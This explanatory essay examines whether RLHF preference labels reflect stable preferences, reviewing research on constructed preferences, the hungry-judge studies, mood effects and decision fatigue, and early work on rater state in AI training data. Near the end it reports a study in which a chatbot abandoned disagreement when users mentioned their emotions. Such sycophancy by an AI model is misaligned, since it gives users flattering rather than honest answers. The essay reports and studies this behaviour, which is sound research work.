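# Context-dependent human feedback and the stability of preference labels

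## What is a preference label, and what does training on it assume?

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one output of an AI system is better than another, or a score that someone gives to a single output. Companies collect these labels from paid raters, and sometimes from ordinary users, to train language models to produce outputs people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which one model learns to predict the raters' judgements and a second model learns to produce outputs that the first one scores highly. RLHF treats each label as a somewhat noisy measurement of the rater's fixed preference. Psychologists and survey researchers have doubted for about sixty years that people's judgements generally reflect fixed preferences.

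Developers no longer train models on human labels alone. In mathematics and programming, they can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for getting it right, and AI models now write some of the feedback that people used to give. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's 2026 course on RLHF describes preferences as what developers turn to when no right answer exists, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that safety training, personalization and evaluation still depend heavily on preferences, but argues that many labels may not reflect real preferences at all. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that the balance between human and AI feedback in the newest models is unknown.

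### From the rater's screen to the trained model

In an example from Lambert's lecture, two models respond to a prompt for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A rater picks poem A, which is in tidy rhyming couplets, over poem B, which is looser. Some interfaces also let raters show how strongly they prefer a response, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, for example, or an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers usually discard this extra detail before training and keep only which response won.

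For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team used rankings for some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model with its final layer removed so that it outputs a single number for a given prompt and response. Training adjusts the model until winners tend to get higher numbers than losers.

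The raters take no part in the next stage. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much the language model can exploit flaws in the scores. The rater's view of the goldfish poems now affects training only through its small contribution to those scores.

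*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO computes the score from the model's probabilities relative to those of the starting model, so it keeps the same assumption about where labels come from.

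That assumption is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to large neural networks. The paper compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the odds of one beating the other.

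Suppose poem A scores 1.39 higher than poem B. Since exp(1.39) is about 4, the odds are four to one, and the formula predicts that raters choose A about 80% of the time. Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. When a rater picks A, training widens the gap in proportion to the 20% predicted probability of B, and when a rater picks B, it narrows the gap four times as much, in proportion to the 80% predicted probability of A. These changes balance when raters pick A in four of five comparisons. The gap therefore measures how often raters chose A, and it measures how much better A is only if how often they choose it depends on how much better it is.

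### What has to be true for this to work

Rafailov and colleagues describe preferences as generated by a reward function that nobody can observe. Reading a label this way requires at least four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

- The rater has a preference. Someone with no view whatever about goldfish poems still has to click on one of them.
- The question captures that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater with a private but steady reading of the word will look perfectly consistent while answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind.
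- The preference would be the same on another day, or in another format.
- Whatever error remains cancels out over many labels.

The third assumption allows a rater's answers to vary, as long as the probability of each answer stays fixed. A rater who randomly picks A four times out of five fits the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and training on those labels is defensible. But if the choice depends on something missing from the model's input, such as whether the rater has eaten, no single probability describes the rater, and the fitted score is an average over the conditions that happened to hold during data collection.

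Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is plainly better. These mistakes cancel out over many labels. With 1,000 independent labels and a true rate of 80%, the observed rate will typically be within a percentage point or two of the truth. But collecting more labels doesn't remove a shared error, meaning one that pushes many raters the same way. If some feature of the job lowers every rater's chance of choosing A to 70%, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, and the gap in score settles near 0.85 instead of 1.39.

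Testing the finished model may not expose any of this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, warns that judging a model with the same pool of people who trained it is "perilous". A good result shows that the model fits their judgements, but it doesn't show whether those judgements capture what anyone cares about.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labelling tasks plausibly meet these assumptions, particularly where one response is clearly better than the other. They worry about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where raters may still be forming a view as they label.

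### Two kinds of disagreement

Preference labels can conflict because different raters want different things or because the same rater judges inconsistently. People usually assume the first. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they considered high for so complex a task, but an agreement rate like this can't distinguish between the two causes.

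The 80% preference for poem A in the earlier example could arise in two ways. Eight raters in ten could always prefer A while the other two always prefer B, or every rater could prefer A on four days out of five. If each person answers once, both situations produce the same data, the same 68% agreement between randomly paired raters, and the same gap of 1.39. In the first case, a developer might reasonably build a model that adapts to each person, but in the second there is no stable difference between people to adapt to. Telling the two cases apart requires asking the same rater the same question again, which the makers of preference datasets rarely do.

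### Three kinds of context

"Context" covers several things that can change an answer, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

The stored record of a preference label normally consists of a prompt, the responses and the choice. It does not include the rater's state while judging, such as hunger, mood, stress or tiredness.

A label can also depend on how the question is asked, including the wording, the order of the options, the scale and the instructions. Instructions alone can reverse a label. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

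Whether an output is good can also depend on where it will be used. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which is harmful coming from a chatbot but can be useful for training a toxicity detector. Early in the project, they asked raters whether outputs were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the outputs would eventually be used. The raters also had to guess what the user wanted, because they hadn't written the prompts themselves.

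Any of these becomes hidden context when it affects a label but isn't given to the model trained on that label. Some are better reasons for a label to change than others. Two opposite labels on the toxic text can both be correct, one for each use, and a model should learn the difference. There seems to be much less reason for a model to learn that a response is worse because the rater had missed lunch.

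### Preferences that people build while answering

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations stand out at that moment. The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, in which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

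In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If both answers came from the same underlying preference, the chosen bet should also get the higher price. But 127 of the 173 (73%) reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, later putting a higher price on the long shot.

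Carelessness cannot explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled people who have one true preference and sometimes misreport it. The closest such model predicts equal numbers of mismatches in both directions. In fact, people chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of the responses, and only 3.1% showed the opposite mismatch. The pattern also appeared in a smaller experiment with real payouts, long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider. Their explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said that his valuation of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

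*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit preference reversal. They used better incentives and tried to rule out thirteen possible flaws, but still found the effect. Later experimenters eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It is hard to see how an equivalent penalty could be applied to a rater comparing two poems.

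Slovic borrows a contrast between two views of what values are, and it fits RLHF well. On the first view, values exist in the way body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. On the second, people make up their values as they answer. Bradley–Terry with an allowance for error is a version of the first view. The gambling results are evidence against the first view as a general account of judgement, though they do not establish how often raters of AI outputs behave like the gamblers. The parallel is close enough to take seriously, since developers also collect both choices between two responses and scores for single responses, and sometimes turn the scores into winners and losers for training.

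### Answers from people with no opinion

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. Test–retest agreement, the rate at which people give the same answer when asked the same question again, was only about 65% on a typical question. Coin-flipping would have produced 50%.

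Converse found that answers from the first round predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. For a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, the data almost perfectly fitted a very stark model in which a small group had completely stable views and everyone else answered at random. Other questions fitted it less well. Under that model, 65% agreement would mean that roughly three people in ten held a real view, since half of the remaining seven would match by chance.

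Critics blamed the survey questions for the inconsistency Converse had found. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated that vague wording accounted for nearly all of it. The argument ran for decades because randomness in measurement and randomness in opinion look alike in the data. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, separated people by whether they knew which candidate stood on which side of an issue, and averaged four economic questions to reduce measurement error. Views in 1972 and 1976 correlated at 0.88 among Americans who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and at 0.36 among those who got all four wrong. Vague questions should have affected both groups, so this result favours Converse. Freeder and colleagues estimated that only 20–40% of citizens hold stable views on many policy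 issues.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater comparing two concrete responses often has an easier job than a voter asked about housing policy. They still found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They class this as a non-attitude because a greeting gives a person almost nothing to have a preference about. Another rater gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They class that as a constructed preference because the answer can reasonably seem balanced or evasive. The classification takes some judgement, and they admit that the two categories overlap. It also affects how developers should use the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or down-weight the greeting scores, but treat the role-model scores as weak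 evidence and try to improve the question.

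## Do hunger, mood and tiredness change people's judgements?

If people form some preferences while answering, their physical state at the time could affect the answer. The most famous evidence comes from parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that Israeli judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the judge took a break to eat. Psychologists call this the hungry judge effect, although the researchers did not measure hunger.

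### The parole study

The data covered 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch split each day into three sessions. Judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and turned down 64% of requests. The researchers counted a postponement as a rejection, because either way the prisoner stays in prison for now.

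Danziger and colleagues then controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. Cases heard early in a session were still more likely to get a favourable ruling, and all eight judges showed the pattern. They suggested that judges tire as they make one decision after another, and then choose the easier option of changing nothing. Favourable rulings seemed to take more work. They took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long.

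A meal break provides food, rest and perhaps a better mood, so we can't tell which of them caused the recovery afterwards. When one of the paper's analyses included both the minutes elapsed and the number of cases heard, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. People get hungrier as time passes, however many cases they hear, so this result fits tiredness from deciding better than it fits hunger. It is weak evidence, though, because the two measures are closely correlated (0.72).

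### Could the order of cases explain it?

The argument depends on late cases being similar to early ones. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded in a 2011 reply that the cases differed. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they win parole less often. Even a judge who never tired would therefore reject more requests towards the end.

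Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they took lawyers into account. In the original paper, they had also said that the order of cases mostly depended on when lawyers arrived, that lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't see the proceedings, and that judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) points out that they did not say whether the decline was still as steep with lawyers in the model, and he doubts that it was.

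Glöckner's own objection is that the way judges schedule cases could produce the same pattern. A judge with five minutes left before lunch may not want to start a case that will overrun, and favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit. In his simulation, 36% of all cases merit a favourable ruling. With five minutes left, only 12% of those cases are short enough to start, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases heard in that slot end favourably. The long case that the judge put off then opens the next session and pushes up the favourable rate there. The simulated judge decides every case correctly and never gets tired or hungry, but the resulting graph looks a lot like the real one.

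The weak point of this explanation is that the judge must have some idea how long the next case will take. Glöckner thinks the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might be enough of a clue. When he removed this foresight from his simulation, the pattern vanished. A drop of roughly 15 percentage points returned when he copied the original study's practice of discarding the last 5% of cases in each session and let neighbouring rulings resemble each other slightly. He estimates that planning could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points, less than the roughly 60 that Danziger and colleagues observed. Planning also can't easily explain why judges were so generous first thing in the morning.

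The original effect is also suspiciously large. Psychologists often express effects as d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them, and call 0.8 large. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a d of 1.96. By contrast, 23 laboratories jointly tested whether one mentally demanding task impairs performance on the next and found a d of 0.04 among 2,142 people, which is indistinguishable from zero. A morning of parole hearings may well be more draining than a laboratory task, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

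Two of the original researchers and new collaborators analysed a new set of 804 rulings from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The approval rate fell from about 60% to around 30%, roughly half the original drop. After controls, each later place in the session lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

This dataset was detailed enough to test the objections. Prisoners in the first three cases of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two suggests that lawyers account for only about three points of the difference between early and late cases. Glöckner's explanation implies that the first cases in a session should be longer than the last, but Meier and colleagues found no such difference. The decline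 was smaller but still present when they left out the first three or the last three cases.

These are the best replies to the critics so far. They come from a discussion paper that shares two authors with the original study, and outsiders can't easily check them because a confidentiality agreement prevents the team from distributing the data. There is still a moderate link between a case's position and its outcome. Fatigue could explain it, but nobody has shown this directly. Meier and colleagues also mention a study in which the link ran the other way, with asylum judges less likely to approve the applicants they saw first.

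### Judges who fast

A more direct test of hunger would look at judges who go without food for a known number of hours. *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) comes close, with data on about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges. Muslims who observe Ramadan neither eat nor drink between dawn and sunset. The length of the fast depends on latitude and season, and Ramadan shifts through the seasons over the years, so observant judges in the same court fast for longer in some years than in others. Courts in both countries assign cases to judges at random, subject to workload, so non-Muslim judges hearing similar cases provide a comparison group.

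Muslim judges acquitted defendants more often when the Ramadan fast was longer, the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsher. Each extra hour of fasting went with a rise in their acquittal rate of 4 percentage points in Pakistan and 7 points in India. Non-Muslim judges showed no such change. In India, Muslim judges' acquittal rate was about 20 points higher during Ramadan than in other months. Higher courts were slightly less likely to overturn these rulings on appeal, so the extra leniency doesn't look like carelessness.

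Ramadan also brings prayer, disrupted sleep and a religious emphasis on restraint, so the results don't show that hunger makes people merciful. The researchers knew how long the prescribed fast was on a given date or in a given month, but not whether a particular judge kept it or how many hours into the fast a ruling came. In India, the increase also appeared to last for several months after Ramadan, which hunger from fasting can't explain, although those estimates are imprecise.

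Mehmood and colleagues lean towards a cultural explanation but leave the mechanism open. In a news report, *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), one of them compares the ritual's idea of clemency to the spirit of Christmas. Judges in Pakistan told Mehmood that during Ramadan "we are too lenient", so they seem to have noticed the change. The study is good evidence that something about a religious season can shift serious judgements, and it rules out the simple generalization that judges without food are harsh.

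### Hunger and choices about food

The evidence is much clearer when the choice is about food. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered 200 office workers in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The workers could choose a healthy snack, such as an apple or a banana, or an unhealthy one, such as a chocolate bar. The researchers asked some of them just after lunch, when they were likely to be full, and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. They also varied whether the snack would arrive just after lunch or in the late afternoon. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

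| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People ordered more filling snacks for times when they expected to be hungry, which makes sense. But being hungry when they chose also raised the share by 22 percentage points in the first column and 16 in the second, even though that hunger would be long gone by the time the snack came. Hunger on the day of the choice had more than half as much influence as hunger on the day of eating. People could change their minds when the snacks arrived, and many who had ordered fruit took chocolate instead.

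The economist George Loewenstein calls a state "hot" when a bodily drive or emotion, such as hunger, pain, craving or anger, strongly influences behaviour, and "cold" when none does. People in either state underestimate how differently they would feel in the other, which he calls the hot-cold empathy gap. Smokers who aren't craving a cigarette, for example, underestimate how much they will value one when the craving returns.

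With Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, Loewenstein later turned the idea into a formula, which they called projection bias:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

Someone with an α of 0 predicts perfectly, and someone with an α of 1 assumes that the future will feel exactly like now. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth €2 to a worker when she is hungry and €1 when she is full. If she has an α of 0.4 and chooses just after lunch for an afternoon next week when she will be hungry, she will expect the bar to be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = €1.60 to her, which is 40 cents too low.

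The worker's preferences can be stable under this formula. She has one steady value for chocolate when hungry and another when full, and both are correct for the state they describe. Her mistake is using one to predict the other. A hungry person who asks for chocolate now may be reporting a real want accurately, though how much weight that report deserves is a separate question. Errors arise when she answers for herself next week or for someone else. Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein found that thirsty people tend to assume others are thirsty too. That result deserves more attention than it gets in this context, because AI raters usually have to judge what another user would want.

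Other studies support the special role of food. In *A Meta-Analysis of Blood Glucose Effects on Human Decision Making* (2016), Jacob Orquin and Robert Kurzban combined 42 studies of how people decide when their blood sugar is low. Low blood sugar made people willing to pay or work more for food and less for other things. It also made them more impatient about food and, to a lesser extent, about money. People with low blood sugar relied more on intuition in decisions unrelated to food. So hunger can affect other decisions, but its effects there are weaker and different. These findings don't imply that hungry people generally become harsher or more negative.

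### Mood as information

People who are asked to judge something complicated may rely on how they feel. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed this in 1983 after telephoning people on sunny and rainy days and asking how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days. But when the interviewer first asked about the weather, people called on rainy days reported being just as satisfied as those called on sunny days.

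Schwarz and Clore argue that people find it hard to judge their whole life, so they use their current feeling as a quick answer. Someone who feels low takes that as evidence that life is going badly. Once they notice the rain, they can attribute the feeling to the weather and stop treating it as evidence about their life. On this account, mood changes a judgement only when people mistake where the mood came from. Psychologists call this theory *mood as information*, and it would apply equally to a hard question about an essay, a job candidate or a chatbot's advice.

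*The temperature effect on perceived income*, which studies whether heat changes how people in China describe their own earnings, discusses another way mood might affect judgement. People in a bad mood may remember bad experiences more easily, and then judge by what they remember. The two effects would need different remedies. Pointing out the weather should help someone who is misreading a feeling, but it wouldn't obviously help someone who is mostly remembering bad experiences.

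The original study had only 84 people in six conditions, or 14 per condition, and much larger studies have mostly failed to find anything like its effect. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013), Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the weather with life satisfaction among more than a million Americans surveyed over five years. Most weather conditions made no difference, and the few links they found were so small that only a sample of that size could have revealed them.

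Some surveys do find an effect. *How weather conditions affect well-being*, a review, cites German research in which people reported higher life satisfaction in good weather. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a large Chinese study that found slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days. An effect that small could be real without supporting the large swing reported in 1983.

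A null result for weather doesn't settle whether mood changes people's judgements, because weather may be a poor way to change mood. In *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, Yarkoni (2015) argues that temperature, rain and humidity have little influence on how people feel, although many believe otherwise. He also admits that he never published his own analysis of the question, and the published record probably contains too few null results.

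Changing people's mood directly is a better test. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Stevie Yap and colleagues, 2017) reports nine repetitions or close variants of earlier mood studies, with between 118 and 401 participants each. Most found no significant effect on life satisfaction or happiness, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than in the original research. This is fairly damaging to the theory that mood changes people's judgements, because judgements of one's whole life were supposed to be its clearest example.

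To argue that moods sway judges, Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study which reported that US immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. The legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the study in 2022 and found coding and data errors. Correcting them cut the estimated effect by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the sample to cover 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed sign.

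The most relevant positive evidence comes from online reviews, where people score a product or service much as raters score a response. In *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* (2022), Leif Brandes and Yaniv Dover matched 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with the weather at the reviewer's home, where rain after the trip can't have spoiled the stay. People wrote 6.5% more reviews on rainy days, and the ratings were about 0.1 points lower. Brandes and Dover think rain worsens people's mood, which fits their data, but they didn't measure mood. Part of the difference in ratings also reflects who decides to write a review when it rains. Raters working through an assigned queue don't choose whether to give a rating in the same way, so only the effect on the score itself would carry over to them.

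### Tiredness and long runs of decisions

Decision fatigue is the idea that a long series of demanding decisions makes people put less effort into later ones. Danziger and colleagues favoured this explanation for their judges, and it has a lot of apparent support elsewhere. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which family doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, presumably because writing a prescription is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) followed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. The longer the nurses had gone without a break, the more they favoured the cautious option of sending the patient to another professional that day.

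In most of these studies, nobody can say which decisions were right, but earnings forecasts can be checked against the earnings a company later publishes. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 such forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts after issuing many forecasts in a day. This is some of the better evidence, although analysts presumably have some say in the order of their work and might leave the companies that are hardest to forecast until last.

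Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, examined 82 publications and found that 45% of the quantitative tests showed significant decision fatigue. Chance would produce about 5% if fatigue had no effect and researchers planned every test in advance and published all of them, but those conditions don't hold here. Maier and colleagues complain that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it poorly.

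That flexibility makes the idea very easy to confirm, so a result that fits it is only weak evidence for it. A tired nurse might finish calls sooner because she asks fewer questions, or take longer because she thinks more slowly, and a researcher could present either result as fatigue. A researcher could also say that parole judges who become harsher through a session are falling back on the safe option, and that asylum judges who become more generous have lost the energy to argue.

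Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to remove the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. They used calls to a Swedish medical helpline, where nurses rate on a five-point scale how urgently each caller needs to be seen. They first explored about 203,000 calls to find the fairest comparisons, then fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to a second set of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. A journal agreed in principle to publish the study before anyone knew the result, so a null finding would not keep it from being published.

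One comparison used calls from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about 40 minutes and handled four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in an essentially random order, so the tired nurses didn't get different kinds of patients. The other compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break, which is the closest anyone has come to repeating the parole study with cases in random order.

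Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for a type of complaint, and would give more urgent ratings overall. They found neither effect. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

The headline sample size somewhat overstates the data used in the comparisons, since strict selection rules left about 9,600 calls for the one on overlap and 4,900 for the one on breaks. The researchers designed the test to detect a d of 0.2, which is equivalent to people choosing an option 50% of the time instead of 40%. The test is much less informative about a change of two or three percentage points. Experienced nurses following a familiar routine may also cope better than people doing unfamiliar work.

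Still, two details make the result hard to dismiss. In the initial data, urgency ratings did change with the time of day in a pattern that looked like decision fatigue. The team set this pattern aside because different kinds of patients call at different hours, but many earlier studies rely on patterns like it. Emil Persson, one of the four researchers, is also unlikely to have been looking for a way to discredit the idea, since he had previously led a study in which orthopaedic surgeons scheduled about 40% of patients for an operation at the start of a half-day shift and only 20% at the end.

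### Which effects hold up?

The evidence that hunger, mood and tiredness change people's judgements is strongest when the person's state is obviously relevant to the choice, as hunger is to choosing a snack. It is weaker for judgements that depend less on what people want right now, such as whether a prisoner is a risk or a patient needs a doctor. Most preference labels are judgements of this second kind, so researchers need to test separately whether a rater's state affects them.

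| Effect | What the person is deciding | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger makes people choose more indulgent food | What they want now | Well supported |
| Present hunger distorts choices of food for later | What they will want | Well supported |
| Later cases in a session get fewer favourable parole rulings | Someone else's release | Contested; found again at about half the size, cause unknown |
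| Hunger makes judges harsher | Someone else's guilt or release | Contested; never tested directly, and fasting judges were more lenient |
| Fasting makes judges more lenient | Someone else's guilt | Contested as an effect of hunger; the religious season may explain it |
| Mood strongly changes reported life satisfaction | How their own life is going | Failed at its original size; a small effect remains possible |
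| Rain lowers the ratings in online reviews | How good a past stay was | Contested; about 0.1 points in one large study |
| A run of decisions changes professional judgement | What someone else needs, or what will happen | Contested; failed in the most rigorous field test |
| One demanding task impairs the next | Performance in laboratory tasks | Failed in a test by 23 laboratories |

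## Has a rater's state been shown to change AI training labels?

A rater's state has not been shown to change the labels that train language models. No known experiment has measured or altered people's hunger, mood or tiredness while they compared a model's responses, although an AI company could have run one without publishing the results. Researchers do have a detailed hypothesis, some simulations, a few studies of mood in other online work, and datasets in which labels drift over time.

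### The rater-state hypothesis

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress pushes raters' preferences in the same direction. Some raters compare responses to prompts about suicide or abuse. Others may spend part of their week labelling violent material for safety filters and carry the strain into preference work. Reports of such strain come mainly from content moderation, and public sources rarely show whether the same people do both jobs.

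They define three terms. A *rater state shift* is a systematic, lasting change in a rater's state caused by working conditions and wider pressures. A *rater state confound* occurs when the recorded label reflects that state instead of a stable judgement of the responses. An exhausted rater who still picks the response she would have picked when rested has undergone a shift without producing a confound. *Correlated rater state bias* means that the confounds are correlated across raters, for instance because they share an employer, a schedule and a queue of grim prompts. Even without that correlation, averaging across raters would not remove confounds that push labels in the same direction.

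The proposed direction is quite specific. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think strained raters favour responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and put off practical advice, a style they call "survival level emotional authenticity". They make five predictions:

- Raters' taste for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- Models show the style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
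- Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models validate far more than they redirect people towards help or solutions.
- On borderline prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support over a stock refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about how finished models behave, which a more ordinary cause, deliberate design, could explain nearly as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast their pattern with training that makes a model equally warm on every topic. But a developer who wants a chatbot to be gentle with the bereaved and brisk about tax forms would get much the same pattern from well-rested raters. The two authors list deliberate design among the alternative explanations and accept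 that their tests of finished models can't rule it out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. It samples at least five responses to each prompt and measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. A planned pilot would apply the audit to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, to test whether the measurements are reliable. Tulu 3 is an unusual choice for studying fatigue in human raters, because OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in its DPO training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this to ask whether an AI judge can pass on its own emotional style, and they say the pilot cannot show that rater state caused any of the measured patterns.

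To illustrate the possible size of the problem, they suppose that strain affects 20% of labels and shifts preferences in those labels by 15 percentage points, for an overall shift of 3 points. Nobody has measured either number. The hypothesis also relies partly on the theory of mood as information, whose best-known demonstrations have held up poorly.

### Language models in the role of moody raters

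*It's Up to Interpretation*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports studies in which language models acted as raters in different emotional states. Different states produced different preferences, and pooling the labels hid the differences. The usual measures of agreement between raters could not distinguish them from random noise.

The result about agreement should carry over to people, but the result about preferences may not. A model that plays a sad rater draws on what people have written about sadness, including stereotypes, and no real hunger or lack of sleep affects its answers. Those answers may reflect what people believe sadness does to judgement, which could be quite different from what it does.

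Models can also react strongly to a mention of feelings. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested prompts with an added statement that the user had been feeling, for example, angry, lonely or joyful. In most conditions, the statement made Google's Gemini 22 to 45 percentage points more likely to abandon disagreement or partial agreement and take neither side. The statement described the mood of the user, not of a rater the model was playing, so the parallel is loose. Still, I would be surprised if a passing mood moved human raters that far, given how small the surviving effects in people are.

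Simulated raters are still useful for planning. Researchers could use them to pick out pairs of responses that seem sensitive to mood, or to check that an analysis finds an effect they have planted.

### Mood in other kinds of labelling

A system that accounted for rater state would need an estimate of how much mood affects labels. In her master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) had to assume a figure. Her system uses each rater's past accuracy, mood and tiredness to choose who should label the next item. All the raters are simulated, in three groups of 30, and the items have correct answers, such as which digit an image shows.

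Mortágua assumed that each point of mood above a rater's average, on a ten-point scale, raises accuracy by 6% and each point below lowers it by the same amount. She based this on workplace research that linked one point of mood to about 8% more productivity, and reduced the figure because productivity also depends on speed. She found no usable figure for tiredness, so she tried accuracy penalties of 2% and 4%, applied after 50 labels and again after every 20 more.

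The thesis reports fewer labelling errors when the system considers mood and tiredness. This is expected, because the simulated raters make mistakes according to the same rules that the system uses to choose between them. The result estimates the gain from better scheduling if the 6% figure is right, but provides no evidence for that figure.

In *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) asked 600 online workers to choose a picture matching their mood, then gave each worker one of four small tasks through an ordinary web page or one of two chatbots. Their headline finding, that workers in a pleasant mood produced work of over 20% higher quality, was the best case. Accuracy differed significantly by mood only when workers looked up shops' ratings through a chatbot. Workers in pleasant moods got 68% right with one chatbot and 63% with the other, compared with 46% and 43%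 for those in unpleasant moods.

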